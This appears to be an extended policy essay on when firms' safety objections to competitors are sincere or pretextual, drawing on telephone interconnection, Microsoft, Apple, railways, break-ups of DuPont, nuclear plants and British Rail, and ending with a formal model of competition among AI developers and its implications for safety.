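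AT&T argued that the whole network should have a single manager and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but would have kept the general ban, fearing "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) nevertheless struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and because AT&T had not shown the general risk to be substantial. Telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude equipment that actually caused harm. The Supreme Court of California later read the decision as requiring proof of actual or probable harm, not just possible harm.

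### Bell's protective devices

From January 1969, AT&T required customers to connect their own equipment through a protective device that it supplied, installed and maintained for a charge. It also kept for itself the equipment that sent control signals, such as the dial. It could instead have published standards for other companies' equipment.

*Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, by the economic historian Peter Temin, describes how a committee of AT&T engineers arrived at this rule. Working in an atmosphere of crisis, they used scant data about minor hazards to construct disaster scenarios. They paid little attention to the outside equipment already on the network. Small independent telephone companies had connected to it for years, military bases had plugged in their own equipment without protective devices, and television networks sent sound over it. Temin concedes that these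 were special cases under controlled conditions, but they were varied and apparently caused no trouble.

His account suggests that AT&T acted more out of fear than as part of a plot. Its chairman, H. I. Romnes, publicly welcomed competition, and a box that screened out bad signals would spare the company from inspecting its rivals' designs. But AT&T charged the owners of outside equipment for the box, arguing that ordinary subscribers should not pay for other people's experiments, and it seems not to have considered how this would look in an antitrust case. A safety measure adopted in good faith could therefore still make competitors' equipment more expensive to use.

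The Justice Department asked for a formal investigation of the ban on customers using their own signalling equipment. In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), the FCC majority preferred informal technical conferences. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, pointing out that the agency had not held any such conference in eight months. He wrote that a regulator that delays lets the established company hold off competitors until it has had time to adapt.

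### What could go wrong

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical opinion. Its panel included a vice-president of Bell Laboratories and an assistant vice-president of AT&T, along with people from computer companies, a railway and Xerox. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) agreed with Bell that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. A companion chapter, the National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, explains how:

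- Badly made equipment could put mains voltage on the line. Repair workers handled cables of up to 2,700 pairs of wires with bare hands, because rubber gloves were too clumsy for splicing, and the protectors then on telephone lines usually did not react to 110 volts.
- A signal that was too strong could add noise, or other people's conversations, to calls sharing the same long-distance system. The limit was about a sixteenth of a milliwatt at the exchange, averaged over three seconds. Someone who is talking gains nothing by exceeding it. Someone sending data gets fewer errors by turning up the power, at other users' expense.
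- Equipment that upset the electrical balance between the two wires of a line could cause interference on neighbouring lines.
- The long-distance network used a tone of 2,600 hertz to control calls. A device that produced a similar tone by accident could cut a call off or cause the company to bill it wrongly.

The network had no filters or limiters to correct such signals, so the danger was real. But the panel also found that engineers of ordinary competence could understand and meet the necessary limits, and that either Bell's protective devices or a properly enforced certification programme would protect the network. Bell's own people sat on the panel, so the finding that certification alone would be enough is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking by Bell's competitors.

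There was much less evidence that customers' equipment had done damage. State regulators, who feared that lost equipment rentals would push up household bills, studied 1,523 cases of trouble using data from AT&T. In April 1973 they announced that customers' equipment had clearly hurt the quality of service. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* recounts that the FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Bell's telephones broke down too, so a list of faults in customers' equipment means little without such a comparison.

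The comparison does not prove that direct connection was safe. Most customers who followed the rules in 1973 had a protective device between their equipment and the line, so similar fault rates could mean either that the devices worked or that nobody needed them. Temin says experience over the next few years showed the devices were unnecessary, which fits AT&T's failure to prove harm at its antitrust trial.

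In 1974 the FCC took up the case of an answering machine powered by four batteries, assuming that four batteries could not hurt a telephone network. According to History of Computer Communications, the maker had designed the machine wrongly, and it could harm the network in some circumstances. The case is a good argument for testing even equipment that looks harmless, but not for letting a competitor do the testing.

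### Registration under Part 68

In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, which became Part 68 of its rules. A manufacturer who registered a model could sell it for connection to the telephone network without a protective device. Unregistered equipment could still connect through Bell's protective devices, about 160,000 of which were in use by 1978.

As it stood in 1999, the FCC's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* defined harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing equipment, and worse service for anyone other than the user and the person at the other end of the call. The last item wrote the Hush-A-Phone ruling into the definition, so a telephone that only made its owner sound bad did not count as harmful. The technical rules set limits for hazardous voltages, leakage current, signal power,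 line balance and interference with billing, closely following the dangers the National Academy panel had listed.

Manufacturers tested their equipment, or paid a laboratory to do it, and sent the results to the FCC, which decided whether the model qualified and could revoke a registration. A telephone company that traced harm to a customer's equipment could disconnect it temporarily, but had to tell the customer, who could correct the fault or complain to the FCC. Bell therefore kept the power to disconnect equipment in an emergency but could no longer decide in advance who could enter the market. A government agency could skip registration for secret defence equipment if compliance would reveal sensitive information, but it had to certify that the equipment met the technical limits or would not harm the network, and trained staff had to install it.

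The most expensive requirement Bell objected to was that it register its own telephones. The FCC included them because registration could be used to hinder Bell's rivals if only they had to register. Bell first estimated that compliance would cost it $350 million, then reduced the figure to $94 million for the first year after the FCC simplified the rules and exempted most equipment already in use. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). One judge dissented, partly because telephone companies had been connecting their own equipment for about a century and the FCC had given no reason to think it had suddenly become dangerous. He was probably right that registering Bell's telephones made the network no safer, but the requirement meant that Bell would bear the cost of any needlessly strict standard it persuaded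 the FCC to adopt.

Direct connection of registered equipment began in late 1977, nine years after the Carterfone decision. By 2000 the FCC typically took two to four weeks to approve an application. The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles, and left detailed standards and most approvals to private bodies. The FCC is unlikely to have done this if it still regarded outside telephones as a serious threat.

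### Microsoft's security exception

A voltage limit protects against bad workmanship, but software must also withstand attackers who study its interfaces. A dominant software company therefore has a better argument for keeping some interfaces private.

A federal court's final judgment against Microsoft in November 2002 required the company to disclose the Windows interfaces that some of its own programs used, and to license the protocols by which Windows computers communicated with its servers. Under a narrow security exception, Microsoft could withhold material, such as keys and authorisation tokens, whose disclosure would compromise the security of particular installations of antivirus, encryption, authentication, licensing or copy-protection systems. It could also withhold anything that a government agency lawfully ordered it not to disclose. For some security-related interfaces, it could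 require an applicant to show a real business need, have no record of software piracy, and submit its product to third-party testing. Three outside experts with access to Microsoft's source code monitored compliance.

Nine states and the District of Columbia had refused to join the settlement and asked the court for wider disclosure. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified in May 2002 that the disclosure would help hackers and virus writers and could endanger national security. He acknowledged that one Windows component, which passed messages between programs, contained a coding mistake serious enough that publishing its protocol would put customers at risk.

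That testimony supports both sides. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But attackers can also find flaws without documentation, so the danger justified a delay while Microsoft fixed the mistake, not permanent secrecy for the protocol. The court's wording dealt with this fairly well, because a competitor needs the general design of a protocol to build a compatible product but has no use for a key, which is dangerous in anybody's hands.

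### The CrowdStrike failure

The argument resumed after 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's software ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike reported in August 2024 that the update had made the software look for a twenty-first item of data when the program had supplied only twenty, so it read memory it should not have read.

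A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off its operating system as Apple had, because of an understanding with the European Commission. Microsoft had publicly promised in December 2009 to give makers of security software access to the same Windows interfaces that its own security products used. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security, as long as it complied with competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the matter, either before or after the crash.

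The undertaking required Microsoft to give competitors the same access as its own security product, whether or not that included the kernel. Microsoft could have moved its own product out of the kernel and built a safer interface for everyone, but it could not shut competitors out and stay there itself. Microsoft's claim still has some merit. When it restricted changes to the kernel in Windows Vista in 2006, the security companies Symantec and McAfee objected, European regulators took an interest, and Microsoft agreed to provide new interfaces. After that, any attempt to close the kernel carried a legal risk.

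The design also had ordinary engineering reasons. In a blog post about a week after the crash, Microsoft explained that security software ran in the kernel because this let it start early, see activity across the whole machine and resist attempts to switch it off. Those reasons would have applied even without the undertaking. Apple began moving other companies' security products out of its kernel in 2019, after building another way for them to watch for threats.

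Microsoft then did much the same. It met with security companies and government officials in September 2024, and in June 2025 it announced a preview of a Windows platform that would let their products run outside the kernel. It also required its security partners to test updates and release them in stages. The new platform would not have been possible if the undertaking had compelled the old design. The duty probably made change slower and more awkward, but Microsoft's claim that it explains the design is mostly an excuse.

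### Phones under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes interoperability duties on the largest technology platforms. Since March 2024 Apple has had to allow outside app stores on iPhones in the EU, and in March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must open features such as notifications and automatic pairing to other companies' watches and headphones. Under the act's safety exceptions, Apple may take measures to protect the phone's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must also justify those that apply to outside apps and stores.

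Apple uses the first exception for notarisation, its check of every iPhone app for malware and other basic problems, whichever store sells the app. The check does not cover the app's content. Notarisation is closer to Part 68 than to Bell's old ban, except that the dominant firm runs the check itself.

Apple has published mostly warnings about the result. In September 2025 it called for the repeal of the DMA, arguing that outside app stores exposed users to more scams and malware. It also objected that other companies had asked for the full content of users' notifications and the history of the Wi-Fi networks they had joined. The second complaint deserves attention because a Wi-Fi history can reveal where a person lives, works and sees a doctor, and Apple cannot control the data once another company has it. But that complaint is about what might happen, and Apple's statement gave no count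 of infections or thefts traced to the new stores.

The best-known incident concerned content more than security. In February 2025 an outside store began to offer a pornography app that Apple would not have allowed in its own. The app had passed notarisation, which was not designed to keep out such material.

Google reported in August 2025 that it had found more than 50 times as much malware in Android apps from internet sources as in apps from its own store. Google has an interest in the result, and Android was much more open than the iPhone, since people could install files that nobody had checked. The figure is good evidence that checking matters, but it has little bearing on iPhone stores whose apps all go through notarisation.

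The lack of reported harm on iPhones is weak evidence too, because so few people use the outside stores. Setapp Mobile, one of the better-known stores, closed in February 2026. To measure the DMA's effect, researchers would need rates of malware and fraud per installed app, from Apple's store and the others, inside and outside the EU. Apple is best placed to collect those figures and has not published them.

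### Railways and toxic gas

American railways object to carrying dangerous cargo rather than to serving competitors. Federal law requires them, as common carriers, to provide transport on reasonable request, even for chlorine, which water plants and chemical factories use, and other gases that are poisonous to inhale. Such cargo is well under 1% of their traffic, but a single accident could cost a railway more than its insurance would pay.

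In June 2004 a Union Pacific train hit another train at Macdona, Texas, and three people died after chlorine escaped. In January 2005 a train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train. Chlorine from a punctured tank car killed nine people, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes.

Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, to declare that it need not quote rates for carrying chlorine from a plant in Utah to distant customers in Texas and Louisiana. The railway argued that those customers could buy chlorine closer to home, so the long journeys through cities created a needless risk. The board ruled against Union Pacific in June 2009. It found that a nearer supplier did not make the request unreasonable, and that other federal agencies were responsible for deciding how railways could carry the gas safely.

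This division of work was defensible, though Union Pacific was right that a shorter journey exposes fewer people. The board's decision also left nobody responsible for judging whether a particular shipment was worth making. But a railway is also badly placed to judge this, because it would count its own possible losses but not the Utah plant's or the risk to people on the roads if the chlorine went by truck.

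By then the safety agencies had changed the conditions of carriage. A November 2008 rule required railways to compare possible routes for the most dangerous cargoes on 27 factors and choose the safest and most secure. From 2009 new tank cars for toxic gases had to be stronger, and loaded ones could go no faster than 50 miles an hour. Congress also ordered railways to install automatic braking on main lines that carried these gases, to prevent collisions and accidents at wrongly set switches like the one at Graniteville. The original deadline was 2015, but the railways did not finish until the end of 2020.

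The railways had asked for a limit on damages or a way of sharing the cost with chemical companies. Instead, Congress clarified in 2007 that accident victims could sue under state law when a railway had broken a federal safety standard or its own safety plan. This kept pressure on railways to be careful but left them with much of the financial risk of a cargo they could not refuse.

### Telling a pretext from a sound objection

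The railways had no rival to exclude and would have lost business by refusing to carry chlorine, so their fear was sincere. AT&T, Microsoft and Apple all stood to gain commercially from the restrictions they defended. Their claims therefore need closer examination but can still be true, as was AT&T's warning that mains voltage could kill a repair worker.

A firm's treatment of its own products is better evidence of whether its safety objection is sincere than its motives are. Bell approved its own interconnecting devices while it banned the Carterfone, which did not touch the wires. Microsoft said it would have liked to keep other companies' security software out of the kernel, which its own security software used. If the firm's own product creates the same danger but is exempt from the rule, the safety objection is at least partly a pretext. Apple can pass this test for some data, because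 a notification that stays on Apple's devices is less exposed than one that a third party's server receives.

The objections that held up were also specific, checkable claims about a voltage, a secret key or a gas. Even these usually justified only a limit on signal power, a narrow right to withhold keys, or a stronger tank car, rather than an outright refusal to connect or carry.

Independent certification gave outside manufacturers requirements they could design to before spending money on production. Under Bell's veto, the Hush-A-Phone's maker had waited almost eight years to learn that its cup was legal. Certification also held Bell to the same limits and caught equipment that was unintentionally dangerous. Bell could use its veto to block dangerous products too, but the veto gave it no reason to approve safe ones.

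Certification worked so well for telephones partly because a telephone stayed the same after testing. Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's kernel driver, but the crash was caused by a later update file that had not gone through certification. Any product that its maker keeps changing, such as an AI model covered by an access duty, would need checks on the changes as well as on the original.

Bell could not stop deliberate misuse by controlling what people plugged into its network. While its lawyers were warning about answering machines, hobbyists known as phone phreaks were making free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into ordinary telephones. Even a toy whistle could make the sound. The lasting fix was to move the control signals to a separate network.

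## Accident records after break-ups in hazardous industries

Three cases offer evidence about how breaking up a hazardous industry affects safety: the DuPont explosives business, which a court split up in 1912; American nuclear plants that changed owners from the late 1990s; and British Rail, which the government broke up from 1994. They are better evidence than the disputes over connecting to Bell's network, because telephone faults rarely kill anyone.

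Only the DuPont case was an antitrust remedy. State legislatures and regulators restructured the American electricity markets, and Parliament broke up British Rail through the Railways Act 1993. No court had found that the utilities or British Rail had violated competition law. But the practical problem is much the same whoever orders the change, because new owners take over dangerous equipment and people who worked under one management may end up in different companies. However, legislators can write new safety rules at the same time, while an antitrust judge mostly has to rely on existing safety regulation.

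### The DuPont decree

The Justice Department sued DuPont on 31 July 1907, according to Hagley's *Company Chronology*. Thompson's *Trust Dissolution* (1919) describes how DuPont and its allies had spent the previous 35 years fixing prices and underselling newcomers until they joined or sold out. In *U.S. v. Du Pont de Nemours & Company* (1912), the US District Court for the District of Delaware issued a final decree dividing the plants among DuPont and two new companies, Hercules and Atlas.

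| Product | DuPont's market share, 1907 | Plants DuPont kept | Plants for Hercules | Plants for Atlas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamite | 71.5% | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Black blasting powder | about 64% | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Black sporting powder | 73.6% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Smokeless sporting powder | about 64% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Smokeless powder for the government | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

DuPont made its sporting and military smokeless powder at the same two sites in New Jersey, so the last two rows count those sites twice.

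The decree let DuPont keep the military plants without giving a reason. According to Thompson, the court thought that dividing the work among competitors would tend to destroy the "practical and scientific co-operation" between DuPont and the government and make the results less certain. The Defense Department later made a similar argument against breaking up Bell. Thompson adds that the government also made powder in its own plants, which gave it some control over the price it paid.

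This exemption limits what the case can show. The court divided the business in explosives that miners and hunters used, but it left the product with the most military value with one company. DuPont went on to supply much of the Allies' smokeless powder in the First World War. Nobody knows how well three competing suppliers would have done, though supporters of the exemption could cite DuPont's wartime supply as a success.

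The new companies received working plants, capital and a share of DuPont's existing contracts, not just a patent licence. For at least five years, DuPont also had to give them the use of its research and experimental work on reasonable terms. When the case returned to court, Woolley (1921), in *United States v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co*, wrote that DuPont had been obliged to staff them with experts "equal to its own". The 1912 decree mentions capital, facilities, information and the use of DuPont's organisation, but not staff. Either way, the court took care that the new companies would have the expertise to make dynamite. Its aim was to make them effective competitors, and the decree contains no safety terms.

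The danger of explosives also affected how the court divided DuPont. Woolley explains that explosives cost far more to ship than their ingredients did, so manufacturers built plants close to the mines and quarries that used the explosives. Beyond a certain distance, freight charges left no profit on a sale. The court therefore gave each new company plants in several regions that DuPont had dominated.

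### The powder makers' safety institute

The explosives manufacturers formed a joint safety body, the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), within months of the break-up. The IME dates its founding to a 1913 meeting in Chicago that government regulators had encouraged because accidents were multiplying. In 1914 it issued a standard design for storage buildings and the American Table of Distances, according to its *History of IME Safety Library Publications*. The table set out how far stored explosives should be from places such as houses and railways, depending on the quantity.

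A predecessor association developed the table in 1910, while DuPont was still whole, according to Thomas and Satkowiak (2017) in *Institute of Makers of Explosives Safety Analysis for Risk (IMESAFR)*. The break-up therefore should not be credited with it. The change in 1913 was in the membership. Two earlier associations had failed because they could not attract all the manufacturers (Hopler, 2014, *The founding of the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME) Chicago, 1913*). Smaller companies may have been more willing to join once DuPont was less dominant, but pressure from the regulators explains the change at least as well.

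It is unknown whether the plants became safer. Neither the decrees nor Thompson's account includes accident counts, and Woolley's opinion covers the danger of explosives only as it affects freight and competition. Comparing safety before and after the division would be difficult anyway, because European war orders soon caused a huge expansion and drew many new companies into the industry.

Britain has some figures from an earlier period, though they cover the growth of an inspected industry and not a break-up. Munroe's *Notes on the Literature of Explosives* summarises the government inspectors' report for 1890. In five years, the number of explosives factories had risen from 108 to 123 and the workforce had grown by nearly a third. There were 132 accidents in making, using or misusing explosives in 1890, slightly below the ten-year average of 137.8. More factories therefore need not mean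 more accidents if they are inspected, although one year's count is weak evidence.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

About half of all commercial US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers when electricity markets changed. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied how safety changed. Under the old rules, a utility could generally recover its approved costs from customers, even if a reactor ran poorly. An independent producer sells power at market prices and earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut down.

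According to the 2011 working version of Hausman's paper, some policymakers feared that companies pursuing profit would ignore safety. Others expected better management, partly because the new owners would work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns.

Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities. Her measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned shutdowns and other events that could start an accident. The sold reactors became safer relative to the others and also generated more electricity. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites earlier work by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that sold plants used their capacity far more fully and attributed the gain mainly to shorter outages.

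These results fit the second prediction. A fault that shuts down a reactor without warning costs its owner money and puts stress on the safety systems, so preventing it helps both profit and safety. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during refuelling and repairs, so shorter outages can also reduce that dose. But these are the measures on which profit and safety are most likely to improve together. They are weaker evidence about precautions that cost money every year and help only in a disaster.

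The direction of Hausman's result deserves more confidence than its exact size. The United States had only about 100 reactors, and events such as fires are uncommon at any one, so a few incidents can noticeably change an estimate. The plants were also not sold at random. If states were more likely to restructure where plants had been badly run, those plants had more room to improve.

The study also probably does not show the effect of dividing an industry. The sales separated reactors from the utilities that distributed electricity, but they also brought many reactors under a few specialised companies. By Davis and Wolfram's count, the three largest ended up with about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors can apply a lesson from one site to the rest, while a utility with one reactor learns mostly from its own mistakes. Some of the safety gain may have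 come from this consolidation, which is nearly the opposite of the court's division of DuPont.

An owner's incentive to run a reactor safely also depends on whether the reactor is profitable. An owner that expects to close a plant in three years has less reason to install a new part that would last twenty. In an article for general readers, Hausman noted that American reactors were ageing and that some might have trouble staying profitable.

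### British railways after 1994

British Rail ran both the track and the trains until the government divided it into about 100 organisations. Railtrack took over the track and signals, other companies ran the trains, and contractors did the maintenance. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) analysed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents.

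Accidents had already been falling under British Rail, so Evans extended its downward trends past 1994 and compared the private railway's record with them, rather than with the years before the break-up. This test is fairly demanding because it assumes that British Rail would have kept improving.

The privatised railway had fewer accidents in every class than expected from the earlier trend. Only deaths in collisions and derailments were higher than expected, because of a single crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. He told BBC News (*Rail 'safer' after privatisation*, 2007) that about 150 people had probably lived who would have died if the old trends had continued.

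That figure depends on what British Rail would have done, and there was no second British railway for comparison. If British Rail's safety gains would have slowed as cheap improvements ran out, the private companies did even better than Evans estimated. But its safety might also have improved faster, since new trains and automatic braking were becoming available regardless of who owned the network. The estimate of 150 lives saved is therefore much less certain than the narrower finding that accidents did not increase.

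Other countries' experience is consistent with this. In a report for the International Transport Forum covering Britain, Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union, Evans found no evidence that rail restructuring had harmed safety, though few studies were available.

### The Hatfield crash

On 17 October 2000 an express train derailed at Hatfield, north of London, when a rail broke under it, killing four people. Railtrack owned the rail, and the contractor Balfour Beatty inspected and maintained it. The official investigation's final report, published in 2006, found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work and to get the rail replaced.

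People in both companies had known about the damage. The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?* reported that the rail had stayed in place for months after the fault was known, and that Railtrack would have owed the train companies compensation if it had closed the line to replace it. British Rail had disliked delays too, but the new contracts made one company pay another for them, and Railtrack had to decide whether to close the line knowing it would have to pay.

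This is the clearest case of the boundary problem that the Defense Department feared at Bell. It doesn't contradict Evans, because the division of responsibility could have contributed to Hatfield while other changes prevented a larger number of accidents. Christian Wolmar, a railway writer whom the BBC quoted against Evans, thought the sell-off had contributed to several crashes, and he may well be right about some. But a single organisation can also fail badly. In 1988, when British Rail still ran the whole railway, 35 people died at Clapham Junction because a technician had left a loose wire in the signalling.

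After Hatfield, Railtrack imposed speed limits across the network while it looked for similar cracks. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, estimated that the railways' productivity then fell to its lowest level in four decades. He suggested that an excessive focus on safety might be partly responsible and had also distracted from punctuality. Some of the good safety record after 2000 was therefore probably expensive to achieve.

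The government also partly reversed the original design. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, replaced Railtrack in 2002 and soon began to take track maintenance back from the contractors. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted twelve consecutive years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun, up to the end of 2019. This excellent record, however, dates from a period when one company again both owned and maintained the track.

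### Conditions behind the better records

Where a business was divided seems to have mattered more than how many companies resulted. DuPont's successors received whole factories, and reactors were sold as complete plants. The British government divided a railway whose parts had to work together, so the track's owner, its inspectors and the train companies all had different contracts to protect. If a court must divide a hazardous business, these cases suggest that each successor should fully control the equipment it is responsible for.

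Outside supervision was strong in two of the three industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve the transfer of each reactor's licence and kept its own inspectors at the plants. British railways had a long-established inspectorate, and the new companies needed official acceptance of their safety plans before they could operate. The powder companies faced much looser rules, and Congress did not require a federal licence to make explosives until 1917, during the First World War.

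Owners also lose a great deal in an accident, which gives them a reason to prevent one. An explosion destroyed a powder maker's plant and killed its workers, and a reactor owner could lose a billion-dollar asset. But American law caps what a reactor owner must pay for a nuclear accident, so the public would pay some of the cost of the very worst one. Hatfield also shows that a company can worry more about the certain cost of closing a line this week than about a crash that may never happen.

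Reactors and railways also stayed in the hands of a few licensed operators, but new firms could enter commercial explosives more easily. Stevens (1912), in *The Powder Trust, 1872-1912*, observed that making powder took little capital and that high profits kept attracting new firms, so entry did not depend mainly on the break-up. Military smokeless powder had a single private supplier, and the court left it that way. In 1921 Woolley's court also let Hercules buy a competitor, Aetna.

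In all three industries, the dangerous equipment mostly moved from one experienced owner to another, and the total amount hardly changed. These records therefore don't test how a remedy that gave new holders copies of a dangerous capability would affect safety.

### Disasters too rare to count

Accident counts work best for accidents that happen often. In *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000), Evans analysed 31 years of crashes, from 1967 to 1997. After he finished the paper but before it was due to appear, the Ladbroke Grove collision, by far the most severe accident in Britain involving modern trains, killed 31 people (30 in his early count). In May 2020, he published his report on twelve years without a fatal crash. That August, a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland, killing three people.

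Neither accident shows that Evans had miscalculated. He estimated the rate of fatal train accidents in 2019 at 0.17 a year, or about one every six years, and events that rare come irregularly. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none is:

chance of no accident = e^(−rate × years)

At a rate of 0.17 accidents a year, the chance of three years without an accident is 60%. If a badly designed break-up doubled the rate, the chance would still be 36%. Three years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the break-up had done no harm.

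The problem is much worse for severe nuclear accidents. Suppose a reactor has one chance in 10,000 of a severe accident each year. Fifty reactors would then have about a 95% chance of getting through a decade without one. If new owners doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 90%, and almost any study of accidents would find no difference.

Researchers can get more data by counting warning signs, as Hausman did with unplanned shutdowns and as railway inspectors do with trains that pass red signals. But this only captures dangers that somebody is looking for. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The regulator had wanted reactors of this type inspected by the end of 2001, but the company persuaded it to wait until February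 2002. The corrosion had gone on for years without causing an accident, a fire or an unplanned shutdown.

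## Whether more competitors means less care, and whether rivals may cooperate on safety

Accident counts are little help with disasters that have never happened, so arguments about competition and AI safety rely heavily on formal models. The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Skipping precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

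### The race model

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, that can let the least capable team match the most capable. If µ is 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap between them. Skill therefore matters much more than risk-taking when µ is high.

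Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others are doing. With n teams, the answer depends on what they know:

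- If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose a precaution of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x ÷ (e × n − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams therefore gamble the most.
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins. Its precaution equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to 1.

Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a precaution level of 0.7, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That would give the runner-up nearly a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. Overtaking stops being worthwhile only once the leader cuts its precautions to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

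For an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding a team never makes the race safer when the teams' capabilities are all public or all unknown. When capabilities are public, more teams usually narrow the gap between the best two, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

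When teams know only their own capability, adding a team can reduce the risk if µ is high enough. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But the benefit is small, because the risk is already low by that point. At an enmity of 1, three teams become safer than two once µ passes about 5.1, where the chance of disaster is about 5%. Five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3, where the chance is about 2.5%.

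Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. When µ is 4 and capabilities are private, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk with five teams from 33% to 4%. That is lower than the 8% risk with two teams at full enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams would usually help, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations in which the new teams did not know each other's capabilities. The successors of a divided AI developer would not meet that condition. They would start with the same methods, models and knowledge, so each would know roughly what the other could do, and neither would have much of a lead. In their model, a break-up would therefore be worse for safety than the arrival of an unrelated competitor.

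### Reasons a monopolist might be less careful

In this model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by skipping precautions, so it would take all of them. The model therefore compares competition with a perfectly careful monopolist. Real monopolists can be complacent and can hide it from regulators and customers.

Customers can leave a careless supplier only if they have an alternative. A hospital whose AI supplier leaks patients' records can move to a competitor, so the supplier has a reason to prevent leaks. This pressure works best for failures that hurt the customer. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most subscribers will have no complaint about the service.

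Liability covers harm to strangers too, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $600 billion could pay in full for $500 billion of damage. If a court had already split it into six equal companies, the one responsible could lose only about $100 billion, so its owners would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters. A break-up therefore probably weakens this incentive, unless the law requires each successor to carry enough insurance.

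Insurers can reward safety by charging careful companies less. In a competitive market, the saving lets a careful company undercut a careless one. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They are more likely to help with ordinary failures, such as data leaks and faulty advice.

Competitors also have the skill to find each other's mistakes and a motive to publicise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests together, though only on publicly released models (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A sole frontier developer would have no equally experienced outsider to check its work.

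Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, consider both sides of this argument. They think the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a lot, but serving one more user costs very little, so the average cost falls as more people use it. Scarce chips, data and talent also make entry harder.

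They think concentration could let a developer invest more in safety because it would not have to rush. But they think it would also weaken the pressure to maintain quality, encourage regulatory capture, and spread any flaw in a dominant model across the economy. They therefore want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, requiring them to meet standards for safety, privacy and reliability, make disclosures, and offer equal access.

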